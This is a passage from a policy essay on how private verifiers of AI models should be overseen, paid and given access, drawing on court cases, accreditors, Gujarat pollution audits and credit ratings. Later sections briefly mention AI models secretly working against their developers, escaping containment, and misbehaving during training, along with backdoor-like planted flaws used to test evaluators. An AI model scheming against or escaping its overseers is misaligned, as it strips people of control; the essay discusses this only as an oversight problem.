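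The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, writes and enforces national rules for thoroughbred racing. After a court objected to the original law, Congress gave the FTC power to change the authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted this arrangement for rule-making, but in 2024 it held that the authority had too much freedom to investigate and charge people because the FTC's review came too late. The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*. The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded in June that the new case did not change its earlier decision. Courthouse News reports that the Sixth Circuit also reconsidered and again upheld the law because of the FTC's oversight. According to Legis1, both sides have asked the Supreme Court to review the dispute.

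For now, an AI self-regulatory organization could safely draft rules for an agency to approve. It should probably not be able to suspend a model or expel a member until a government official has reviewed the decision. Voluntary schemes carry less legal risk because optional certification involves little government power. The White House accord is not legally binding, so it avoids this risk altogether.

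### Why legal safety makes a board more exposed

A president could misuse the same powers that make an SRO lawful. A supervisor that must approve every rule can delay one, and a supervisor that can edit rules can insert an exemption for a friendly company. If the officials in charge refuse, *Slaughter* lets the president replace them.

Thomas proposes staggered terms of more than four years for governors, which would help somewhat. If a board had 12 governors on six-year terms, two seats would open each year, or eight during a four-year presidential term. Under his plan, the supervisor could veto candidates for all eight. Eight-year terms would reduce this to six seats, or half the board. The statute should also let governors stay until their successors take over. Otherwise, a hostile supervisor could empty the board by vetoing every candidate.

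Congress could instead have the supervisor appoint the governors, as the SEC appoints the board that oversees company auditors. That would strengthen public control, but a new administration could replace the governors.

Limiting the grounds for overruling the board is riskier in court. A statute might require the supervisor to approve any rule consistent with the law, which would leave no room for political preferences. The original horse-racing law did roughly that, and the Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2022. *Consumers' Research* may have relaxed the requirement behind that ruling, but an agency's approval still means little if the agency can't withhold it.

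Thomas's approach, which limits the subjects on which the supervisor can write rules, is safer. The supervisor would also have to invite public comment when it asked the SRO for a rule and give reasons for whatever it did. A president could still get his way, but it would take longer and leave a record.

Judicial review depends on that record, and Anthropic's experience suggests that it offers limited protection. The company won its final ruling in California six months after the ban, but within another month a second court had upheld much of the Pentagon's exclusion. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, while a start-up might have agreed to the department's terms. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, which a supervisor could invoke in almost any dispute over hacking or biological weapons. Courts can do even less about informal pressure, such as a private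 phone call to the head of a verifier.

### Universities and their accreditors

University accreditors resemble licensed AI verifiers. They are private associations, and the colleges they assess pay them. The Education Department decides which accreditors to recognise, and only colleges with a recognised accreditor can receive federal student grants and loans. The department can't dismiss an accreditor's board, and federal law stops it from adding criteria for recognition. On paper, these limits protect accreditors fairly well from political pressure.

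In a video for his 2024 campaign, Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against universities. In April 2025 he signed an order threatening to withdraw recognition from accreditors that imposed diversity requirements the government considered unlawful. The American Bar Association's council, which accredits law schools, had already suspended its diversity standard in February. A week later, the attorney general told it to repeal the standard permanently or risk losing its status.

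In June 2025 the US Department of Education told Columbia University's accreditor, the Middle States Commission on Higher Education, that Columbia had violated civil rights law in its treatment of Jewish students and therefore no longer appeared to meet the commission's standards. The commission issued Columbia a formal warning that same month. In July officials made a similar complaint to Harvard's accreditor, which replied that a college can have up to four years to correct a failing.

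It is hard to say how far the accreditor was giving in to political pressure. An accreditor has to take a federal finding of discrimination seriously, whoever is president. The warning was also a much smaller problem for Columbia than the government's cancellation of about $400 million of its grants and contracts. In July, Columbia agreed to pay more than $200 million to settle the government's claims. But the episode shows that officials can use a private body's authority without controlling its board, as long as they control something the body can't do without, which for accreditors is recognition. California's IVOs will depend on the state in a similar way, although the stakes are lower because developers can operate without them.

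The two accreditors' different responses also suggest that slow procedures are useful. Harvard's accreditor could point to a timetable that existed before the dispute. A law on AI verifiers could set how long a developer has to answer a complaint, so that a verifier under pressure can't shorten that time.

### The NRA and its insurers

Insurers can be easier to pressure than accreditors because any one client is a small part of an insurer's business. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association, the main American gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. Lloyd's of London underwrote insurance that the NRA promoted to its members, some of which broke New York law. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives from Lloyd's. The NRA claimed that she offered to overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business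 with gun groups. Lloyd's cut ties with the NRA a few months later.

In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticise a group and enforce insurance law, but they may not threaten a group's insurers to punish its speech. The Court had to assume that the NRA's account was true, so it didn't decide what Vullo had said. In July 2025 an appeals court held that she was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018.

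The ruling would give some protection to a developer under Weil's insurance scheme. If Tern's chief executive criticised a governor, the state's insurance regulator couldn't lawfully pressure Tern's insurer in retaliation. But Tern would first have to find out about the pressure, and the insurer would have little reason to mention it. The ruling also concerns punishment for speech, so the First Amendment would be of little use if an official acted to help a local competitor and never mentioned anything Tern had said.

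### ICANN after 2016

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit, is the best example of a private body that became more independent. It coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. Until October 2016 it did part of this work under a contract with the US Commerce Department.

The contract gave American officials some influence. In 2005 ICANN was negotiating with a company that wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. Conservative groups complained to the Commerce Department, and a senior official asked ICANN to allow more time for objections. Other governments objected too. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011, after an independent panel had criticised the rejection.

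When the US government let its contract with ICANN lapse, Senator Ted Cruz warned that authoritarian countries would gain control of the internet. Four states sued to stop the change and failed. A decade later, no government has taken over ICANN. In February 2022, days after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russian domains such as .ru. ICANN refused, saying it had to remain neutral. ICANN would have found it much harder to present its refusal as neutral if it had still worked for the US government.

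ICANN had to exchange one kind of accountability for another. Groups representing internet companies, users and technical bodies can now act together to reject its budget or remove directors. ICANN also still has to obey California law. In 2020 the state's attorney general wrote to ICANN, urging it to stop a private investment firm from buying the company that runs .org, and two weeks later ICANN blocked the sale. Many users had also opposed the sale, so his letter may not have been decisive.

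An AI verifier would struggle to copy ICANN's independence. ICANN has its own income from domain fees, and its decisions take effect because network operators around the world choose to use its system. It doesn't need a government licence or enforce American law, so the US government could give up control of it without much of a nondelegation problem. A body with the power to suspend AI models would have to remain under an agency's control. Governments also have less reason to interfere with domain names than with software that might hack into a power station.

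### Insulation from voters

If politicians can't remove a private board, neither can voters. Roberts made a version of this objection to independent agencies in *Slaughter*, arguing that when the president is in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". It is much less clear whom to blame with a private board, especially if the board does the testing, an agency gives the approval and each blames the other.

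Some supporters of private governance want oversight insulated from political pressure for reasons that have little to do with favouritism. *AI governance at a crossroads*, an AI entrepreneur's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, expresses hope that oversight will become more private over time, on the grounds that politicians are too fond of "blind regulations". Voters who want stricter rules could reasonably see this as a plan to ignore them.

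Defenders of the buffer reply that voters keep control through the legislature, which writes the board's mandate and can change or abolish it. They can also point out that presidential control creates accountability only when people can see how the president uses it. The negotiations over Fable 5 were informal. Ball expects the intelligence agencies' new pre-release tests to apply classified standards to models that the public doesn't know exist. Voters can't punish a bad decision they never hear about, and even a well-known decision is just one of many things they consider every four years.

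This reply is convincing for testing but not for deciding what counts as safe enough. If a board finds that a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus in three tests out of a hundred, the public loses little by being unable to dismiss the testers, provided outsiders can check their work. But elected officials should decide whether three in a hundred is acceptable, because that is a political decision.

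## Who chooses and pays the checker

A private board that no politician can dismiss may still depend on the companies it tests. Under California's new law, a developer that wants an assessment chooses and pays its own IVO, and can hire a different one the next year if the report is harsh.

### When honesty pays

Suppose Birch, the invented verifier from the earlier example, finds that Tern's new model falls short of its standard. Birch can fail the model and probably lose Tern as a client, or pass it and hope that nobody notices. Three quantities matter:

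- B is the future profit that Birch expects to keep by passing Tern.
- V is the value of Birch's licence, meaning the profit it expects from all its clients, including Tern.
- p is the chance that somebody discovers the false pass and Birch loses its licence.

If Birch cares only about money, honesty pays only when

pV > B

If B is $12 million, V is $60 million and p is 10 per cent, a false pass gains Birch $12 million at an expected cost of $6 million, so Birch passes the model. The table shows how different changes would affect that choice. All the figures are invented.

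| Change | B | p | V | pV | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12m | 10% | $60m | $6m | No |
| A public body assigns Birch to Tern and pays it | $2m | 10% | $60m | $6m | Yes |
| Inspectors repeat more of Birch's tests | $12m | 25% | $60m | $15m | Yes |
| Birch posts an $80m bond and forfeits it if caught | $12m | 10% | $140m | $14m | Yes |
| Birch earns a $10m accuracy bonus and loses it if caught | $12m | 10% | $70m | $7m | No |
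| More verifiers enter the market | $15m | 10% | $40m | $4m | No |

Under assignment, B is $2 million rather than zero because Birch might hope to sell Tern other services and its staff might want jobs there. The bonus achieves little because a false report would usually go unnoticed. New competitors make things worse because Tern can leave more easily and Birch's licence is worth less.

The condition is especially hard to meet in a small industry. If a verifier has *n* equally valuable clients, failing one of them costs it 1/*n* of its business, while losing its licence costs it everything. Honesty therefore pays only if *p*, the chance of getting caught, is greater than 1/*n*. For a verifier with 100 clients, that chance has to exceed only 1 per cent. But if six frontier developers divide themselves evenly among three verifiers, each verifier has two clients, and the chance has to exceed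 50 per cent. A verifier with only one client would never have a financial reason to fail it.

Real verifiers also take pride in their work and fear lawsuits, so many will be more honest than this arithmetic implies. But the best experiment on the subject suggests that it would be unwise to rely on these motives.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

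Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

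1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

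Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, which made it possible to compare the two systems.

The old system produced largely worthless reports. For particulates, the soot and dust from a factory's boiler, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Auditors also tended to report readings just below the limit, which made a factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

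| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement of compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average under-reporting of pollution (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform thus removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, though some auditors went on cheating.

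About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mainly threatened the worst polluters with severe penalties, so accurate reports gave other plants little reason to pollute less. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

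A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also enlarge the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but warn that these figures are far from definitive.

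### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. In the condition above, assignment and central payment reduced B, the repeat readings raised p, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the reform applied. So the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme or from auditors having more money to spend on equipment.

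There is reasonable evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, just as the bonuses began. The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for surprise checks is weaker. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

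There is no separate evidence for random assignment or for central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats its readings, while an assigned auditor can accept a side payment or skip the work if nobody repeats them. This is convincing as economics, but people who cite Gujarat as proof that random assignment works on its own are claiming more than the experiment shows.

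Gujarat also provides evidence on weaker reforms. Before the experiment, the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors were overstating compliance by 29 percentage points while those rules were in force.

### Competition among raters and garages

Proposals for IVOs usually count on competition to keep verifiers honest. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested that idea in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated. After a merger in 1997, a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth that year to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could see how the older agencies' ratings changed where it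 became a serious rival.

Those ratings rose and became a worse guide to both default and the interest that investors demanded. Where Fitch's share was low, a company with a poor rating was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as one with a good rating, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

Ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which counts against the explanation that default was already harder to predict in those industries. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the reward for a good reputation. An agency that expects large profits for decades will protect its name, but new rivals reduce those profits, which lowers V in the condition above.

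Researchers disagree about whether the effect is real. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the same market and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. A later global study by Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and their colleagues supports the original result. It found that the global agencies gave more inflated ratings after they lost market power, according to HKUST (2023), the Hong Kong university where Hung and Wang work. But when S&P began rating insurance companies in competition with a single established agency, the quality of those ratings seems to have improved. Overall, the evidence weakly suggests that competition makes ratings less reliable.

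Vehicle testing is a clearer example. New York drivers choose a private garage to check their car's emissions, and the state restricts what the garage may charge. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and three co-authors, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. New garages also used leniency to attract business.

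Garages can't compete much on price, so they compete on how readily they pass cars. Most drivers want a pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in who does the test. A garage that lost its licence would lose all of its many customers, so passing one dirty car wouldn't be worth the risk if the state often caught offenders. The widespread leniency suggests that the state seldom caught them.

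This study is observational too, and neighbourhoods with many garages may differ in other ways. But it covers a very large number of tests, and customers tended to leave after a failed test, as the incentive argument predicts.

### What the 2008 crisis adds

Becker and Milbourn studied corporate bonds, not the packages of mortgages at the centre of the 2008 crisis. The difference matters because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't suppress a rating it disliked. To rate a mortgage package, however, an agency needed information that only the issuing bank had. The bank could withhold that information from a strict agency and publish a rating from a more generous one.

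Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis. Its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, has said that reputation matters more than revenue in his business, but in October 2007 he told his board that parts of the market penalised quality in ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes his complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". Issuers wanted high ratings, and investors who already owned a security didn't want to see it downgraded.

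The agencies also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, so the collapse doesn't prove that payment was to blame. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with more specific evidence. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt packages more accurately than the team that dealt with customers. The other found that ratings from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

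Charging investors would be the obvious solution, and credit rating agencies used to do this. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying let investors share reports without paying for them. An AI verifier that charged the public for its reports would have the same problem.

Congress considered assigning the agencies instead. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board choose the agency for each mortgage package and similar product. The final law required a study first, and the SEC never set up the board. Gujarat's regulator did adopt random assignment across the state in 2015. Assignment is therefore practical, but the companies that profit from choosing their own checkers will fight it.

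### Paying regulators to stay alert

Removing the incentive to please a client doesn't give a verifier a reason to work hard. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled this problem for AI regulatory markets in *Both Eyes Open* (2023).

The model's players are AI companies and private regulators. The companies compete to develop AI first, and each can take precautions or skip them. Skipping them is faster, but it risks a disaster, and a penalty if the regulator notices. Each regulator decides whether to spend money on better ways to detect unsafe behaviour. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that have been earning the most.

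The result depends on how government pays the regulators. One option, a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches, ends up discouraging thorough checks. Suppose a thorough check costs $2 million and the bounty is $10 million (both numbers are invented). Companies learn to behave when their regulator is thorough, so it catches nobody and loses $2 million. A careless regulator does better by spending nothing. Regulators therefore become careless, and companies start cutting corners again.

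Bova and his co-authors recommend paying regulators unless government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose each regulator is offered $10 million on those terms. A thorough one keeps $8 million after its costs. A careless one with an unsafe client can expect only $5 million if government discovers half of such failures.

This is a good argument against bounties, but government still has to discover what the regulator missed, which is the hardest problem. If it discovered only one failure in ten, the careless regulator could expect $9 million and would do better than a careful one. And if every company were already behaving well, a careless regulator would lose nothing, so regulators could make less and less effort until somebody took advantage. The model also has no data from real regulators, since no such market exists.

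### Can the threat of revocation keep verifiers honest?

Weil, like Scholl, fears that competing IVOs would repeat the rating agencies' mistake. If nine out of ten IVOs would fail a weak model, its developer can go to the tenth. Weil adds that a liability shield makes this worse, because it gives the developer a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

Developers may choose evaluators that have other business ties to them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their labs, and Anthropic then chose the consulting firm Accenture as a partner. Accenture has many other clients, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival. But it earns money by helping companies use Claude, and it would have reason to protect that business even if somebody else paid for the evaluations.

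Supporters of IVOs such as Ball reply that government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. But revocation provides only V, and the threat of it doesn't deter verifiers if p is close to zero, as it was in Gujarat. Weil objects that a government able to catch lenient verifiers would hardly need to outsource the work. He goes too far, because repeating a sample of tests takes fewer people than doing all of them, but the supervisor does need enough skill to recognise a bad test.

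A large penalty can't fully make up for a small chance of detection either. If Birch had a 1 per cent chance of being caught, its licence would have to be worth more than $1.2 billion before honesty became more profitable. Weil would rely on insurers instead.

### A pooled fund for AI verification

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that developers pay for verification but not choose who does it, an arrangement closer to the Gujarat reform.

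The process would have these steps:

1. An oversight body decides which IVOs are qualified, and for what kind of work. It can withdraw the designation later.
2. The law makes AI companies pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need.
3. A fund administrator with its own separate governance invites qualified IVOs to submit plans for each evaluation.
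4. An independent committee judges the plans on competence and security first, and compares prices only among those that are good enough. If several qualify, it can rotate the work among them.
5. The developer may object that the chosen IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
6. The fund pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result.

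Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto its use. The reserve would raise p. IVOs also couldn't sell a developer advice on fixing the problems they find, which would remove a part of B that central payment alone would leave in place.

Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying IVOs more for finding more failures. This fits Bova's warning about bounties and avoids tempting IVOs to exaggerate trivial faults.

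Their precedents are less helpful than they suggest. American companies have to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, which is a public agency. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board that reviews its content decisions, but the board depends on Meta to add more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closest, because it can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

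The fund would also make IVOs depend on its administrator instead of on developers, so whoever controlled the administrator's appointments could reward friendly evaluators. A random draw among qualified IVOs would limit this, but it might assign a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills. The best compromise is probably a random draw among the few IVOs qualified for each kind of test. But if a field had only two or three, developers would soon know them all, and evaluators who wanted to work for a developer later would still have a reason to avoid offending one.

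The proposal was also written by people with a stake in it. Several work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, and two organise a project that develops shared methods, which is the kind of work the fund would support. They admit that most of the necessary bodies don't exist yet, and that many questions about AI have no validated evaluation method.

### From factory chimneys to AI models

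That last problem limits how much we can learn about AI from the Gujarat result. Two engineers who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar numbers, so if an auditor reports 140 milligrams of soot and the engineers find 300, the difference needs explaining. But two verifiers may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

Some AI tests can be repeated, much like pollution readings. A second evaluator can put the same thousand dangerous requests to the same version of a model and count the refusals. Repeat checks and paying evaluators for accuracy should work reasonably well for such tests, provided the developer preserves the version and the evaluators agree on what counts as a refusal. Repeat checks would also catch a verifier that hadn't run its tests, which was a large part of the problem in Gujarat.

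They would work badly for a judgement such as whether a developer could contain a model that tried to escape. Verifiers paid for agreeing with a second verifier would have a reason to guess what the other will say, and both might settle on the conventional answer. It would also be hard to revoke a licence over an opinion that other experts share. Kalkar and colleagues would instead check whether the IVO followed the plan it submitted, which can expose skipped work but not poor judgement.

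Assigning verifiers and paying them centrally are the parts of the Gujarat reform that transfer best, because neither requires an agreed measure. A verifier that can't lose a client by failing it has less reason to bias its opinion in the client's favor, however subjective that opinion is. These parts of the reform have the least separate evidence behind them, but the reasoning is strong, and it would be odd to let developers choose their own verifiers while waiting for a better experiment.

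Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, which matters because even honest reports would change little if nobody acted on them.

A supervisor could create a right answer where none exists by commissioning a model with a hidden flaw, such as safeguards that fail when a request arrives in a particular format. It could then mix this model in with a verifier's ordinary work. If the verifier missed the flaw, the supervisor would know that the verifier had missed something real. Kalkar and colleagues suggest disguised proficiency tests of this kind, and Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on the same idea. Planted flaws would make p much easier to raise for AI than it first appears, though they can test a verifier only on dangers that somebody has already imagined.

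## What private AI evaluators can see and do

A verifier with no financial reason to lie can still miss a dangerous flaw if it lacks the skill to find the flaw or the developer denies it the necessary access. Supporters of private oversight usually see skill as the private sector's main advantage. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this view and proposes that private firms do most of the auditing under public supervision.

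The argument is plausible, but some of the paper's 48 authors have an interest in it. They work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, all of which could end up doing the audits.

### Who the evaluators are

Most well-known evaluators are small research groups with dozens of staff. METR, a Californian non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Redwood Research works on controlling models that may act against their developers' wishes, Apollo Research tests models for deception, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

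Security firms sell testing as a service. Irregular, which raised $80 million from investors in 2025, tests how well models can hack.

The large consulting and accounting firms are newer to this work but have far more people. Accenture employs more than 700,000, and its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, four times what the Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI. Accounting firms are good at checking internal controls and keeping clients' secrets, but experience auditing banks is of little help in judging whether a model could design a virus.

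Skilled evaluators often come from AI developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology that describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Even without such funding, evaluators who learned their trade alongside developers may look for the same dangers as developers do and miss the same ones.

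The overlap also weakens the claim that private bodies have skills government can't get. A public institute can recruit from the developers too, as Britain's did when it hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind.

### What an audit needs

Testing a model through an ordinary customer account isn't enough to judge its developer. Suppose a company's chatbot reliably refuses to help hackers, but the company keeps the model's files on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copies the files can run the model without the company's filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and can rule out more of these errors.

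| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; training logs; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
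| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; all relevant staff and internal messages; anything else of concern | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with tamper-evident records, several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, checks that the model on sale is the one it examined, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the paper warns that the first two levels are poorly suited to detecting deliberate fraud. An AI developer as dishonest as the breast implant maker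 PIP could probably pass both.

An audit goes out of date quickly even when the developer is honest, because leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and that automated monitoring be added between audits.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a more modest standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. The standard covers the terms on which an evaluator works, so an evaluation could meet every condition and still use a poor test.

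In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter with similar demands, and the total later passed 200. One of its conditions for independence, quoted by AFP, is that an evaluator should have no other "significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture would seem to fail this condition because of its work with Claude, and Anthropic announced that partnership on the same day.

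### The access evaluators used to get

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as any customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that a few got early or deeper access under confidential contracts, and that they mostly tested models once and rarely looked at how the company managed risk. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach level 1, which was the lowest level on the paper's scale and the highest anyone had reached.

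Kalkar and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which developers withheld details of their models, published little about social effects and gave evaluators very short deadlines. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days.

Developers intended a narrower purpose for these tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes them as a way to confirm a developer's own findings and supplement its expertise "where appropriate". If the developer decides what is appropriate, an evaluator will have trouble investigating anything the developer does not want examined.

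Public auditors can have the same difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on a private contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency did not supply all of it on time. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be free to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second proposal is easy to adopt and should be in every contract, because otherwise a developer can gain from withholding evidence from its evaluator.

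### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let evaluators into their companies. The evaluators were to have access like an employee's. Anthropic said they would be able to follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

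According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to.

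METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Trusting new evaluators gradually with dangerous information is reasonable, but it gives evaluators who want more access a reason to please Anthropic.

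OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quote the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
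| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

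These projects are useful, but they give evaluators much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

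Perhaps the most important criticism, from Mowshowitz, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Auditors would check this first under Google's plan and the FRONTIER Act. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

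Apollo's work resembles a level 2 audit in length and in some of the records Apollo can see, but not in access to staff. METR's access at Anthropic is closer to level 3, although a level 3 auditor could also examine the models' design.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals.

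Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. It told Reuters that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions, though it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

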